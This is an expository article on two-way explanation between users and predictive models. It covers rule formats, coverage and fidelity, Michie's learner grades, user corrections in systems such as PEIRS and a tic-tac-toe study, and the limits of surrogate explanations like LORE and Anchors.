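# Turn-taking explanations between users and models: how rules carry justification and correction in both directions

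## Rules as explanations, and why one-way explanation was found wanting

In a turn-taking explanation, a person and a predictive model give each other reasons. The model is a computer program that has learned from past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. It gives its prediction for a case and the rule behind it. The person then accepts or changes the prediction, the rule or both, and the system can use that response in later decisions. The idea draws on explainable AI, which develops ways to show people why a model produced an output, and interactive machine learning, which develops ways for people to correct a model while they use it. These fields long had little to do with each other. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) surveyed work that joins them in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They observed that explainable AI leaves people as "passive observers"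 with no control over the system, and that most interactive learning research does not explicitly consider explanations.

A 2020 study of chest X-rays shows the problem with one-way explanations. Deep neural networks, which are accurate but hard to interpret, extracted clinical features from each image. A decision tree, a branching series of tests, then used those features to predict whether the patient had Covid-19. For one image, the output was "not Covid". The stated reason was a low probability of air-space opacification (clouding of the lung), a high probability of an enlarged heart, and low probabilities of emphysema, collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist found an opacification in the right upper lobe of the same image that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist knew where the explanation was wrong, but the model had no way to incorporate the correction. Srinivasan,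 Bain and Coiera (2022) retell the case in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* and point out that a model built once will keep making the same kind of mistake on the same kind of data.

The radiologist assessed 30 test images and rejected the explanation for 13 of them as incomplete or incorrect, although the model's reported accuracy was over 99%. These 13 included all five predictions that the radiologist thought wrong, four that the radiologist was unsure of, and four that the radiologist agreed with. A simple right-or-wrong button could not have recorded the objections in the last four cases, because the radiologist objected only to the reason for the prediction. The sample is small, and a second radiologist rejected a different set of explanations, so the 13 are better treated as one radiologist's objections than as proven errors.

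### How to read a rule

A prediction is the outcome that a model assigns to a case, such as "not Covid" for an image. A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". A clause is a set of conditions joined by "and", all of which must hold. There is often more than one route to the same outcome, so a rule may contain several clauses joined by "or", any one of which is enough. Logicians call this arrangement disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A bank might use the following invented rule with two clauses:

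IF (income is at least 40,000 AND debts are below 10,000)
OR (the applicant has held the same job for five years AND has missed no payments)
THEN predict "will repay".

For example, one applicant earns 30,000, owes 15,000, has held one job for seven years and has never missed a payment. The first clause fails on both conditions but the second holds, so the prediction is "will repay", and the low income does not affect it. Another applicant earns 60,000 but owes 12,000 and changed jobs last year. The first clause fails because of the debts alone and the second because of the new job, so the rule does not apply. A rule of this kind therefore needs a default, here "will not repay", for cases that no clause covers.

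The form also lets people express disagreement as specific edits. Someone who thinks the rule is too strict can delete a condition or add a clause, either of which can only extend the rule to more applicants, while someone who thinks it is too lax can add a condition to a clause or delete the clause.

An explanation is local if it accounts for one case and global if it describes the whole model. In a DNF, the full rule with its default is the global explanation, and the clause that held for a particular applicant is the local one. Decision trees work the same way, since each path from the top of the tree to an outcome is a clause. The radiologist was looking at one such path.

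In the X-ray system the tree itself made the final prediction. Many models contain no tree and no rules at all. For these, researchers often train a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the complex one, and present the surrogate's rules as the explanation. That raises the question of how well the rules match both the world and the model, and three measures address it:

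Coverage = cases to which the rule applies ÷ all cases

Precision = covered cases in which the rule's outcome is the true one ÷ covered cases

Fidelity = cases in which the rule set and the model give the same output ÷ all cases

Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers and the loan rule applies to 400 of them, so its coverage is 0.40. If 360 of those 400 repaid, its precision is 0.90. Suppose also that the bank actually decides with a neural network, and that the rule with its default agrees with the network on 930 of the 1,000 borrowers. Its fidelity is then 0.93, and for the other 70 borrowers the rule explains a decision that the network did not make. High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy, because a surrogate that copies a bad model perfectly has a fidelity of 1 and all of the model's errors.

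### From justification to teaching

AI systems used rules to explain their behavior well before machine learning became the usual way to build them. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s held specialists' knowledge as rules; the best-known example is MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the first generation of explaining systems largely aimed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, described the basic mechanism in the journal *Zygon*. The program looks for rules whose conditions match the current situation, selects one, carries out its action and repeats the cycle. If the user queries the action, the program displays the sequence of rules that led to it. Michie thought this explained the action "somewhat trivially but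 quite effectively", though the user's query did not change the rules.

Michie's favourite example of a system that offered no explanation at all was a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. It defended the endgame of king and rook against king and queen by looking up moves in a giant table of every possible position. International Masters playing the queen's side could not win, because the program's moves looked absurd to them. They wanted to know the strategy behind the moves, but the only answer available was that the moves were in the table. Michie worried about the same opacity in air traffic control or a nuclear plant, where two supervisors would have to decide whether a strange action was a malfunction. Srinivasan and colleagues quote the conclusion that a responsible design must make decisions "not only scrutable but refutable", so that people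 can challenge them as well as inspect them.

By Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, intelligibility to the user had become a stated aim of machine learning alongside accuracy and cost. In 1988 Michie turned it into a classification with three grades:

- A weak learner improves its predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, such as rules.
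- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

A neural network that outperforms every other model is still a "weak" learner in this sense if nobody can read what it has learned, because the term does not describe performance.

The ultra-strong grade is the demanding one because it requires explanations to be tested by experiment. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) defines the test as the average score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, minus the average score of people who studied only examples. This difference must be positive for the machine learner to qualify. Earlier experiments achieved this with rules from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples and background knowledge.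 But explanations can also hinder learning. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that people learning a simple two-player game did better with machine-learned rules within certain cognitive limits, and did worse than unaided learners with rules outside those limits.

Explanations written by language models have not yet passed the test for ultra-strong learning. In the 2025 trial, 144 people learned how to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Some learned alone, some with explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and some with short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on either of two related tasks. An exploratory analysis found that the short expert texts helped people who had started well, while the language models'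 longer texts did not, even though the models judging them had rated the longer texts highly. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the longer texts, and newer models may well teach better. The mismatch between the judges' ratings and what people learned is the more durable finding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still proposes ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do research.

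Michie's scheme, though rigorous, covers only communication from the machine to the human, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) points out. If people have a limited window of comprehension, symmetry suggests that machines have one too, but Michie's categories don't specify what a person's message must be like for a machine to use it. An ultra-strong learner could teach the radiologist a great deal and still be unable to use the remark about the right upper lobe.

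### Users who correct the reasons

PEIRS, a decision-support system for chemical pathology from the early 1990s, did accept such remarks. It held a tree of rules and exceptions. When a pathologist read the system's reason and rejected it, the rejection led to a revision of the tree that kept the mistake from recurring. Srinivasan and colleagues report that PEIRS was in routine clinical use for about four years and accumulated some 2,000 rules, each from a pathologist's feedback. But it could not form its own hypotheses. The pathologist supplied both the objection and the repair, using features that were largely fixed at the start, so PEIRS could not propose anything the pathologist did not already know.

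Users of a system that learns for itself have to correct something they did not write. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, ran some of the first experiments on this. They gave 13 students without a computer science background emails from a former Enron employee, which two learning algorithms had sorted into four folders. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation: the rule used to classify the message, a list of words that counted for and against the folder, and the similar message that most influenced the classification. Everything was on paper, and participants could cross out, circle and write whatever they liked.

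Nine of the 13 participants ranked rules the easiest to understand, though almost half of the group preferred one of the other formats. Nearly everyone could predict how the rules or the keywords would sort a new message, but only four could do so for the similarity explanations. The comparison is slightly confounded because the rules came from a learner that was right 75% of the time and the other two formats from one that was right 60% of the time, though Stumpf and colleagues found no statistical link between accuracy and the participants' ratings.

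The researchers counted 331 criticisms and suggestions from participants, of which 53% concerned which words the system should consider and 12% how much weight a word should carry. Others required knowledge the system did not have, such as the fact that a message came from the company's chairman. By the researchers' estimate, the two algorithms could absorb a little over half of the suggestions. Some complaints misjudged how the algorithm worked. One participant objected that a single poor keyword had decided a case, but the algorithm had used every word in the message and the explanation had shown only the strongest shared ones. The problem was the explanation's fidelity, so changing the model in response would have been a mistake. Users disagreed with the machine 28% of the time and were wrong in about a fifth of those disagreements.

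Stumpf and colleagues later fed the word-level suggestions into a learner and compared it with one that had received only the corrected folders. Their first method turned each suggestion into a constraint on the learner, such as requiring a certain word to count in favour of a certain folder. Accuracy fell by about 5% with keyword feedback and 3% with feedback on similar messages. Many participants had named words that the learner already relied on, and some constraints forced it into worse settings elsewhere. The second method treated the user's chosen words as a second classifier, which worked alongside the first to label unsorted mail for further training. This raised accuracy for 11 of the 13 participants with keyword feedback, a statistically significant gain, but the gain with feedback on similar messages was not significant.

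Participants understood rules better than the other formats, but the researchers never returned their feedback on rules to a learner, partly because modifying the rule learner would have been considerably more complex. The participants also never saw the system respond to their feedback. A later email tool, EluciDebug, addressed this by letting users directly adjust how much each word counted. Teso and colleagues report that it helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

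Schmid and Finzel (2020), in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, brought correction back to rules. They extended Aleph, an inductive logic programming system, for a project on medical images. A medical expert can ask for a verbal explanation of a classification, correct the classification, and separately correct the explanation. The system uses these corrections as constraints when it adapts its model. The explanations are mutual because the procedure uses the expert's reasons as well as the system's.

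### Why follow-up questions are not enough

An exchange between a user and a system is two-way if the user's reply can change whatever decides later cases, regardless of how many messages they exchange. A single correction that the system retains is enough. A user might ask an expert system for its reasons ten times, or question a modern model about every feature it used, and learn a good deal. But if the next similar case still gets the same answer for the same bad reason, the user has had no influence. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes.

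Teso and colleagues call the two ingredients understanding and control. The radiologist had no control but understood the reason well enough to refute it, which Srinivasan and colleagues accept as sufficient evidence that an explanation is intelligible to a person. They count a person's knowledge as intelligible to the machine if the machine uses it to perform better. The constraints in the email experiment fail that test because, although they changed the learner's behaviour as users wanted, they made its performance worse on average. Answering a model, having the model make good use of the answer and changing what it does are therefore separate, and a system can offer the first without the other two.

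In later work, Baskar and colleagues wrote a formal protocol for the exchange, and Guo and colleagues (2022) built a tic-tac-toe system in which the model and the user take turns, each giving a prediction and the rule that supports it.

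## What each side says in an exchange

*Building Trust in Interactive Machine Learning via User Contributed Interpretable Rules* (Guo, Daly, Alkan, Mattetti, Cornec and Knijnenburg, 2022) describes a tic-tac-toe system that shows a person a board, a predicted winner and the DNF rule behind the prediction. The person can accept or change either the prediction or the rule. A turn is a message that gives a prediction for one case and explains it.

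Tic-tac-toe is a convenient test case because everyone who knows the game agrees on why a player has won, so a reply about a board is easy to check. The two radiologists, by contrast, disagreed about the X-ray model's reasons. Tic-tac-toe also differs from medicine and lending in that people who answer models in those fields hardly ever know the complete rule.

### The user study

Teso and colleagues describe the study in a survey that Alkan and Daly helped to write. The researchers generated explanations with a rule-learning algorithm called BRCG and tested the effect of letting people create, edit and remove rules. They tried both visual corrections and corrections to the rules themselves. Interactivity made people more satisfied with the system. According to Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, interactivity and visualization could both affect how much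 control people felt they had. The study also concerned trust, but Teso and colleagues report a gain in satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a system without trusting its predictions.

Users could answer the model, rewrite its rule and send the rule back, but Tsiakas and Murray-Rust add that the model did not update its prediction in response. The exchange was therefore not two-way in the sense defined earlier.

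So the study's findings cover the participants' experience of answering, not the quality of their rules or whether a model could have used them. The findings also raise the possibility that an interface can make people feel in control of a model they do not control. Nor does asking for feedback always please people. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that it reduced users' trust.

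### The exchange as two messages

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust wanted to give designers a common vocabulary for what passes between people and models. In their notation, every message has a sender, a receiver and an action. The sender either provides or requests an input (such as an image or a board), an output (such as a predicted label) or feedback, which includes ratings and explanations. An action also lists operations, such as selecting an item from a list or modifying one thing to produce another. A pattern is a sequence of messages that serves some purpose.

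The pattern for the tic-tac-toe system, which they call turn-taking XAI (XAI is short for explainable AI), has two messages. In simplified form they are:

Model → user: provide R, given S and W

User → model: provide M and N, given S, W and R

S is the state of the board, W the predicted winner and R the model's rules. M is the user's modified prediction and N the user's modified rules. (The paper's formal definition prints the model as the sender of both messages, but its description makes clear that the user sends the second.)

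R and N are both explanations, one sent in each direction. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust analyse eight systems in this way, and the tic-tac-toe system is the only one in which the user sends an explanation. Another of the eight, NOVA, helps people label emotions in video. It can highlight the parts of a frame that influenced the model's label, but the user can only change the label. An annotator who thinks the label is correct but the highlighted region is irrelevant cannot report this. Users of a third system, an assistant that detects meeting requests in emails, can accept or reject a suggestion and move a slider that makes the model more or less sensitive, but they cannot indicate which words led to a wrong suggestion.

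The second message also refers back to the first. The user's rule is attached to a particular board, prediction and rule, so a system that stores the whole message keeps a record of what the user was objecting to. A rule typed into an empty box would lack that context.

Since the user returns both a prediction and a rule, a reply can take four forms:

- Returning both unchanged is acceptance.
- Changing the rule alone means that the model was right for a bad reason.
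- Changing both is outright disagreement.
- Changing the prediction alone is stranger, because a rule that covers the board already determines the prediction. The user has either made a slip or found a case where the rule fails and has no repair to suggest.

A well-designed interface would ask the user which of the two explanations of that last reply is correct.

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust acknowledge that the notation describes the messages but not their effects on either party, and that it leaves out operations inside the model, such as making a prediction or retraining. A system that deletes N on arrival would have the same two lines as a system that retrains on it. Readers can learn that the tic-tac-toe model never updated only from the accompanying prose. A designer who copied the pattern would still have to decide what effect the reply has.

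### An exchange about one board

An invented exchange can show how much the content of a reply matters. The figures in this one come from a count of real boards. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, includes a file of every board on which a game of tic-tac-toe can end if X moves first. X has won on 626 of the 958 boards, O has won on 316, and 16 are draws. The task is to predict from the nine squares whether X has won.

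Suppose the model displays a board on which X holds the three top squares and the centre, while O holds the middle-left, middle-right and bottom-middle squares. It predicts that X wins, and gives this rule:

IF X holds the centre
THEN predict "X wins".

The prediction is correct. The rule also has some merit, because the centre lies on four of the eight possible lines and a player who holds it wins more often. The rule applies to 458 of the 958 boards, so its coverage is 0.48. X won on 366 of those, so its precision is 0.80.

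The rule has a precision of 0.80, but it classifies fewer boards correctly than a model that ignores the board and always predicts a win for X. X wins on 65% of all boards, so that model is right on 626. The rule, with the default "X does not win" for boards it does not cover, is right on 606. The default is the problem, because X won 260 games without holding the centre and the rule gets all of them wrong.

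The user agrees that X wins but changes the reason:

IF X holds the top-left square AND the top-middle square AND the top-right square
THEN predict "X wins".

This clause covers 78 boards, and X won on all of them. It also explains the board on display. Whether it improves the model depends on how the system interprets what the user means. The table scores several possible rules on all 958 boards, using the same default for each.

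| Rule for predicting "X wins" | Boards covered | Covered boards that X won | Correct predictions out of 958 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X holds the centre | 458 | 366 | 606 |
| X has the top row | 78 | 78 | 410 |
| X holds the centre, or X has the top row | 524 | 432 | 672 |
| X holds the centre, unless O has three in a row | 374 | 366 | 690 |
| X has any one of the eight lines | 626 | 626 | 958 |

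If the user's true clause replaces the model's false rule, the number of correct predictions falls from 606 to 410, because the clause accounts for only a small part of the wins. If the system instead adds the same clause to the old rule with an "or", the number rises to 672.

People give partial reasons like this all the time. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job selection panel. A panel member might explain a preference for one candidate by mentioning a PhD and a high publication rate, then explain a preference for another by mentioning long experience in industry and large grants. Listeners understand that each answer applies to candidates like the one under discussion, and that neither is a complete policy. A program can't interpret the answers this way unless its designers build that in. In Tsiakas and Murray-Rust's notation, N stands for the user's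 modified rules, so a user who wants to keep the old clauses would have to include them. An interface that only asks "why?" will collect local reasons, and its designers should not treat them as global ones.

If the user wants to give the whole rule, it needs eight clauses, one for each row, column and diagonal. Each clause has three conditions, for a total of 24. The six clauses for rows and columns cover 78 boards each, and the two for diagonals cover 90 each. These counts add up to 648, although X won only 626 boards, because on 22 boards X's last move completed two lines at once. The combined rule covers every board that X won and no others, so the default is right for the rest.

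A person would say all of this in four words, "three in a row", but the model's inputs are nine separate squares, with no input for a row. Dix and colleagues call such a term an intermediate feature. An expert derives it from the raw data and uses it to reach a conclusion, as a doctor does when noticing an irregular rhythm in a heart trace. If a system accepts only conditions on its original inputs, the user has to translate the idea into them, which is tedious for tic-tac-toe and may be impossible for a heart trace. Teso and colleagues note that most rule-based systems have this restriction, although some newer work lets people edit rules about higher-level concepts.

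### Labels and verdicts

The simplest thing a user can send back is a label, which takes little effort and gives the model the correct outcome for the case. An objection to the model's reasoning can't provide that outcome. Dix and colleagues illustrate the limits of labels with Query-by-Browsing, a database tool in which the user marks some records as wanted and others as unwanted. The system infers a query from the marks, and if the query is wrong, the user marks more records. The marks show which records the user wants, but not why.

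On the board above, a label would not have helped correct the rule. The user would have confirmed "X wins", and the model would have had no reason to doubt that the centre was responsible. The same would happen on all 366 boards where the centre rule predicts correctly. On 330 of these, X completed a line through the centre, so the rule includes only one of the three squares that mattered. On the other 36, including the example, the centre played no part in the win.

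Users who judge a model's reason can catch errors that they would miss by only labelling its prediction. Dix and colleagues describe an expert who agrees with a model's output but adds that it is "not the right reason for it". Some of the radiologist's rejections were of this kind. A correct prediction made for the wrong reason should worry a user because the same reason can lead to wrong predictions in other cases. X holds the centre but has not won on 92 boards, and the model will get all of them wrong while giving the same explanation it gave for the correct prediction.

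*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposes a framework in which the learner queries the user about a case and explains its query. The user then supplies the label and corrects the explanation. These two signals complement each other because the label gives the outcome and the correction prevents a correct guess from being mistaken for understanding.

A bare "no" to a reason is hard to interpret, though. A user who rejects "X holds the centre" might mean that it is false, that it is true but irrelevant, or that it is relevant but incomplete. The second reading fits the example board, and the third fits a win along a diagonal. Dix and colleagues point out that a person may also reject an explanation because it was incomprehensible or unhelpful. In that case the fault lies with the program that produces the explanations, and the underlying model may be fine.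 A system that adjusted its model after every rejection would sometimes change the wrong part, as it would have by acting on the complaint about the single keyword in the email experiment.

### Edits, new rules and exceptions

When a user edits a condition, the system learns which part of the rule is wrong. Teso and colleagues give three example edits to a rule about people: changing an age from 26 to 30, removing the condition that the person is male, and adding the condition that the person has a job. The first changes the age threshold but keeps age as a condition, while the third narrows the rule. In tic-tac-toe, a user could keep the condition "X holds the centre" and add that X holds the top-left and bottom-right squares. This turns the model's partly correct reason into a correct clause for one diagonal. Coverage drops from 458 boards to 90, and precision rises to 1.

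By removing a condition from a rule, a user can give the system information that labels from past cases cannot. If men in a bank's records repaid more often than women, sex helps to predict repayment in those records, and more labels from the same source would only strengthen the pattern. A user who deletes the condition is telling the system not to use sex, even if it predicts repayment. In medicine the objection is more often about relevance. *Towards Interactive Rule Learning for ICU Readmission Analysis* describes a system that predicts which patients will return to intensive care and can update its rules after feedback. In a pilot study, the updated model could leave out conditions that intensive-care physicians considered clinically irrelevant without losing predictive performance.

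Editing is harder when the model's prediction comes from the default. For example, if X has the top row and O holds the centre, no clause applies, so the model predicts by default that X does not win, and the user has no clause to edit. Teso and colleagues suggest showing the conditions that the case failed to meet. Here the model would show "X does not hold the centre", and the user could reply that this should not count against X. That reply is a first step towards correcting the 260 wins that the centre rule misses, but the user still has to supply whatever should count in X's favour.

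People can also point at features without writing a full condition. Dix and colleagues sketch several ways of doing this in Query-by-Browsing. A user could select whole columns of the table to show which ones to use, though they concede that this is arguably more a choice of inputs than an explanation. Selecting one value in one row is closer to an explanation, since it means "I chose this record because of this". The user could also add that a salary is large, or give an exact rule such as a salary above 10,000. Dix (2025), in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations*, released a working version that accepts both global and local explanations from the user. On the tic-tac-toe board, a user could click the three top squares, which would give the model the right features and leave it to work out that X has to hold all of them.

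Dix and colleagues also propose letting people send weights. A doctor might give an elevated white blood cell count a weight of 0.8, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. Weights suit judgments in which evidence adds up, but they would fail badly in tic-tac-toe, where two squares of a row are worth nothing without the third. Weights on single squares cannot express that dependence, whereas a clause can join the three squares with "and".

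Unlike all of these, a new rule covers cases nobody has shown the user. The top-row clause applies to 78 boards. Labelling those boards one at a time would take 78 labels, and the model would still have to infer what they had in common. Teso and colleagues consider this an important advantage of rules, because one edit can affect many cases and the user can foresee roughly which. A mistaken rule can affect just as many. Rules from several experts, or from the same expert on different days, can also contradict each other, and someone then has to resolve the conflict.

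A rule also leaves out how sure its author is. "X has three in a row" is certain, but a loan officer's rule about job changes may be a hunch. Teso and colleagues note that rules can be probabilistic, but that it is difficult to get the probabilities from experts. Dix and colleagues would have a system treat an explanation as ground truth or as advice, depending on its author's expertise. The two-message pattern doesn't record this difference, so a designer who wants it would have to ask for it separately.

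An exception keeps the existing rule but names cases where it should not apply. Suppose the user answers the centre rule with "unless O has three in a row". X held the centre without winning in 92 games, and the rule wrongly predicts a win in all of them. O won 84 of these, so the exception removes those errors and leaves only eight draws, which raises precision to 0.98. The pathology system PEIRS grew by accumulating corrections of this kind. Exceptions appeal to users because they require no theory of why the rule usually works.

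The exception gives 690 correct predictions, more than adding the true top-row clause does, but it leaves the model's original mistake intact. The system would still explain the example board by the centre square and miss every win without the centre. Anyone choosing between replies by accuracy alone would prefer the exception to the user's true reason, so accuracy is not enough on its own if the purpose is also to get the reasons right.

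### Counterexamples and replies in plain language

A counterexample is a case that breaks the rule. The user might answer the centre rule with a board on which X holds the centre, top-left and middle-right squares, and O holds the whole bottom row. Formally this is a labelled case like any other. Because the user chose it to refute the rule, it also shows which part of the model's reasoning the user doubts, but not what should replace that part.

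A counterexample's value depends on what the rule was supposed to guarantee. If the model presented "X holds the centre" as a rule without exceptions, one board is enough to refute it. If it presented the rule with a precision of 0.80, that figure already accounted for 92 failures, and the user has pointed to only one of them. An interface that hides a rule's precision therefore encourages users to report failures the system has already recorded. A counterexample from outside the training data is more valuable, because it may show that the rule is less precise on new cases than recorded.

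The system can also offer counterexamples. In skeptical learning, an approach used in a system named FRANK, the user supplies labelled cases, and the system challenges a label that seems to contradict an earlier one by showing a very similar case that the user labelled differently. The user might then withdraw or revise one of the labels. Dix and colleagues propose that the user could also defend both labels by naming the difference between the cases, for instance that some property is much larger in the new one. They call this a differential explanation and warn against splitting it into a separate reason for each case, because that would lose the shared features that made the comparison informative.

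Language models allow any of these replies to be written in ordinary sentences. Dix and colleagues imagine a teacher who chooses between two explanations of a scientific concept and adds that the chosen one has better vocabulary for middle-school students. A form with fixed fields would have no place for that remark. Free text can introduce new concepts and criteria, but the system then has to work out what kind of reply it has received. "No, it's the top row that counts" confirms the label on the example board, rejects the model's reason and supplies a new clause. It could also mean that only the top row ever counts, and a system that read it that way would get the 410 correct predictions in the table's second row.

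## Where the model's rule comes from

In the tic-tac-toe exchange, the user disputed the rule "X holds the centre" without knowing whether the model had used the centre square. Some systems use the rule they display to make the prediction, while others make the prediction another way and produce the rule afterwards, so the user may be disputing a reason that played no part in it. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

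### Models that decide by rule

If the model is a set of rules, the explanation is the rule that "fired", meaning the one whose conditions the case met. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025) demonstrate this with a small loan system in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*. An applicant earns $5,000 a month and has monthly debts of $2,000. One rule divides the debts by the income to get 0.4, and another refuses anyone whose ratio is above about 0.35. The program stores each step, so it can print the chain from the refusal back to the two amounts.

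Such an explanation is faithful by construction, but poor wording can still make it less useful. The loan system's simplified version attributes the refusal to the applicant being a person and having a ratio of 0.4. It omits the limit of 0.35, so a user who finds that limit too strict can't see what to change. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* avoids this problem in a system that classifies beers. It pairs each verbal reason, such as high bitterness, with its numerical range (47 to 250).

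People wrote the loan rules by hand. BRCG, the algorithm behind the explanations in the tic-tac-toe study, learns rules from data. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, treat the task as an optimisation problem. The input is a set of past cases with yes-or-no features and known outcomes, plus a limit on complexity. Each clause costs one unit, and each condition in it costs another. The output is a DNF that stays within the limit and makes the following loss as small as possible:

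Loss = positive cases that no clause covers + negative cases covered, counted once for each clause that covers them

The centre rule misses 260 of X's wins and wrongly covers 92 other boards, so it has a loss of 352. Its complexity is 2. Adding the top-row clause covers 66 of the missed wins, which cuts the loss to 286 but raises the complexity to 6. The full set of eight lines has a loss of zero and a complexity of 32, since each line adds one unit for the clause and three for its squares. Dash and colleagues report the same complexity for tic-tac-toe, with 100% accuracy on boards held back from training.

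Trying every combination of clauses is hopeless. Even if a clause can only require each square to hold X, hold O or be empty, or else ignore it, there are 262,144 possible clauses. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, sums up the shortcut, called column generation, in four steps:

1. Start with a few clauses and solve an easier version of the problem, in which the solution can include a fraction of a clause.
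2. Search for a missing clause that would improve this solution, and add it.
3. Repeat until no such clause turns up.
4. Solve the original problem, with whole clauses only, using the clauses collected so far.

On large datasets, the search may reach its time limit before proving that no better clause exists. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a free version in IBM's AIX360 toolkit that replaces the expensive optimisation software with a faster approximate search. In both cases the rule may not be the best available, but it still makes the decisions, so a user who disputes the rule is disputing the actual basis for them.

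Learned rules were less accurate than a random forest on 10 of the 15 datasets that Dash and colleagues tried, though never by as much as four percentage points. A random forest takes a vote among many trees and is too large to read. Learned rules can also look strange to people who know the subject. Nair gave the algorithm only part of the tic-tac-toe data and found that it often expressed the diagonals as the absence of an O rather than the presence of an X. A user who thinks in terms of X's squares would have to translate the rule before replying.

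### Trees that imitate a model

The same algorithm can explain a model that contains no rules if the designer replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the model's outputs. The result is called a global surrogate. The designer runs the model on a large set of cases, trains a small decision tree to reproduce the outputs, and measures the tree's fidelity to the model on cases the tree has not seen. Researchers have used decision trees this way since the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik extracted them from trained neural networks.

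The rule needs to be learned from the model's outputs. Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone from one district, although people there repay as often as anyone else. A decision tree trained on the network's decisions would probably include the district, and a user could then object. The district would probably be missing from a tree trained on repayments, because it doesn't help predict who repays.

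A small tree can't reproduce everything a complex model does. Teso and colleagues point out that a rule-based surrogate must add rules for ever narrower groups of cases to match the model, which makes it harder to read. Designers therefore accept some loss of fidelity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object in *Anchors* that such surrogates lead people to wrong conclusions, especially since it is unclear where the surrogate is faithful.

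### What a fidelity of 90% means for a correction

Consider an invented bank whose network has decided 100 applications. The surrogate has a single test: approve if debts are below 10,000, otherwise refuse.

| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Surrogate approves | 54 | 6 |
| Surrogate refuses | 4 | 36 |

The rule and the network agree on 90 of the 100 applicants, so the fidelity is 0.90. For the other ten, the displayed reason leads to the opposite of the network's decision.

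Someone who reads only the rule will wrongly predict the network's decision for one applicant in ten. These errors could matter a great deal to those applicants, but they do not change any of the network's decisions.

Suppose a loan officer can edit the surrogate's rule. One applicant owes 14,000 but has held the same job for ten years and never missed a payment. The network takes all of this into account and approves the application, but the surrogate's reason is "debts of at least 10,000, so refuse". The officer reasonably objects and adds a clause that approves anyone with ten years in the same job. The clause changes nothing for this applicant, because the network had already approved the loan.

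The clause also covers other applicants. Suppose that eight of the 36 applicants whom both the network and the surrogate refuse have spent ten years in the same job, but the network refused them because of missed payments. The surrogate never mentions missed payments, so the officer had no reason to exclude people who had them from the clause. If the system enforces the new clause, all eight now get loans. The officer has reversed eight of the network's decisions while trying to correct one it never made. If the screen had shown the network's actual reason, the officer would have accepted it and not written the clause.

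Objections are also likely to cluster where the surrogate fails. If the network is fairly good, a reason that leads to the opposite of its decision will often look wrong to an expert. Suppose the officer objects to five of the ten mismatched reasons and to five of the other 90. The surrogate is unfaithful in 10% of cases, but half of the objections concern reasons the network did not follow. Teso and colleagues warn that errors found through unfaithful explanations may exist only in the explanation. They add that asking users to fix these errors is deceptive and that the machine learns nothing from the answers.

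The system can partly fix this with little extra computation by running the surrogate and the model on the same case before showing a reason, and withholding the reason if their outputs differ. This would have prevented the officer's mistake, but it can't catch cases where the two reach the same output using different rules. For example, the centre rule and a network that checks for three in a row both predict a win when X holds the centre but completes a line elsewhere.

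### Rules for one case

A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Teso and colleagues describe LORE, a method that generates artificial neighbours of the case, has the model classify them and trains a small decision tree on the results. The path the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. LORE also identifies what changes to the case would flip the output, which gives the user something specific to dispute. However, the tree is a surrogate and can misrepresent how the model behaves near the case.

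Ribeiro and colleagues' Anchors method searches for a rule that keeps the model's output the same when other features change. It requires the case, access to the model and a way to generate variations of the case. The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each condition that is true of the case, and runs the model on variations that satisfy each resulting rule. It keeps the rule under which the output changes least often and adds more conditions until the results give high confidence that the output stays the same at least 95% of the time. If several rules qualify, it selects the one with the greatest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues call the 95% figure precision, meaning agreement with the model's own output, whether or not that output is true.

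For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the method found that the words "not" and "bad" together were enough for a positive classification. It can also expose odd behaviour. When asked about a photo of a dog, one system answered "dog" to almost any question containing the word "What", including one about a toenail in a flowchart.

Such a rule can be sufficient in nearly every case and still miss the model's reason. This happens with the network that looks for three in a row if the variations are the 958 final boards and the explanation can mention whether O has a line. The rule "O does not have three in a row" covers 642 boards, and the network predicts a win for X on 626 of them, giving a precision of 0.975, well above the threshold. The top-row clause has a precision of 1 but covers only 78 boards. Anchors would therefore select an explanation of X's win that does not mention X, and a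 user who tried to correct it would be misled about how the network works.

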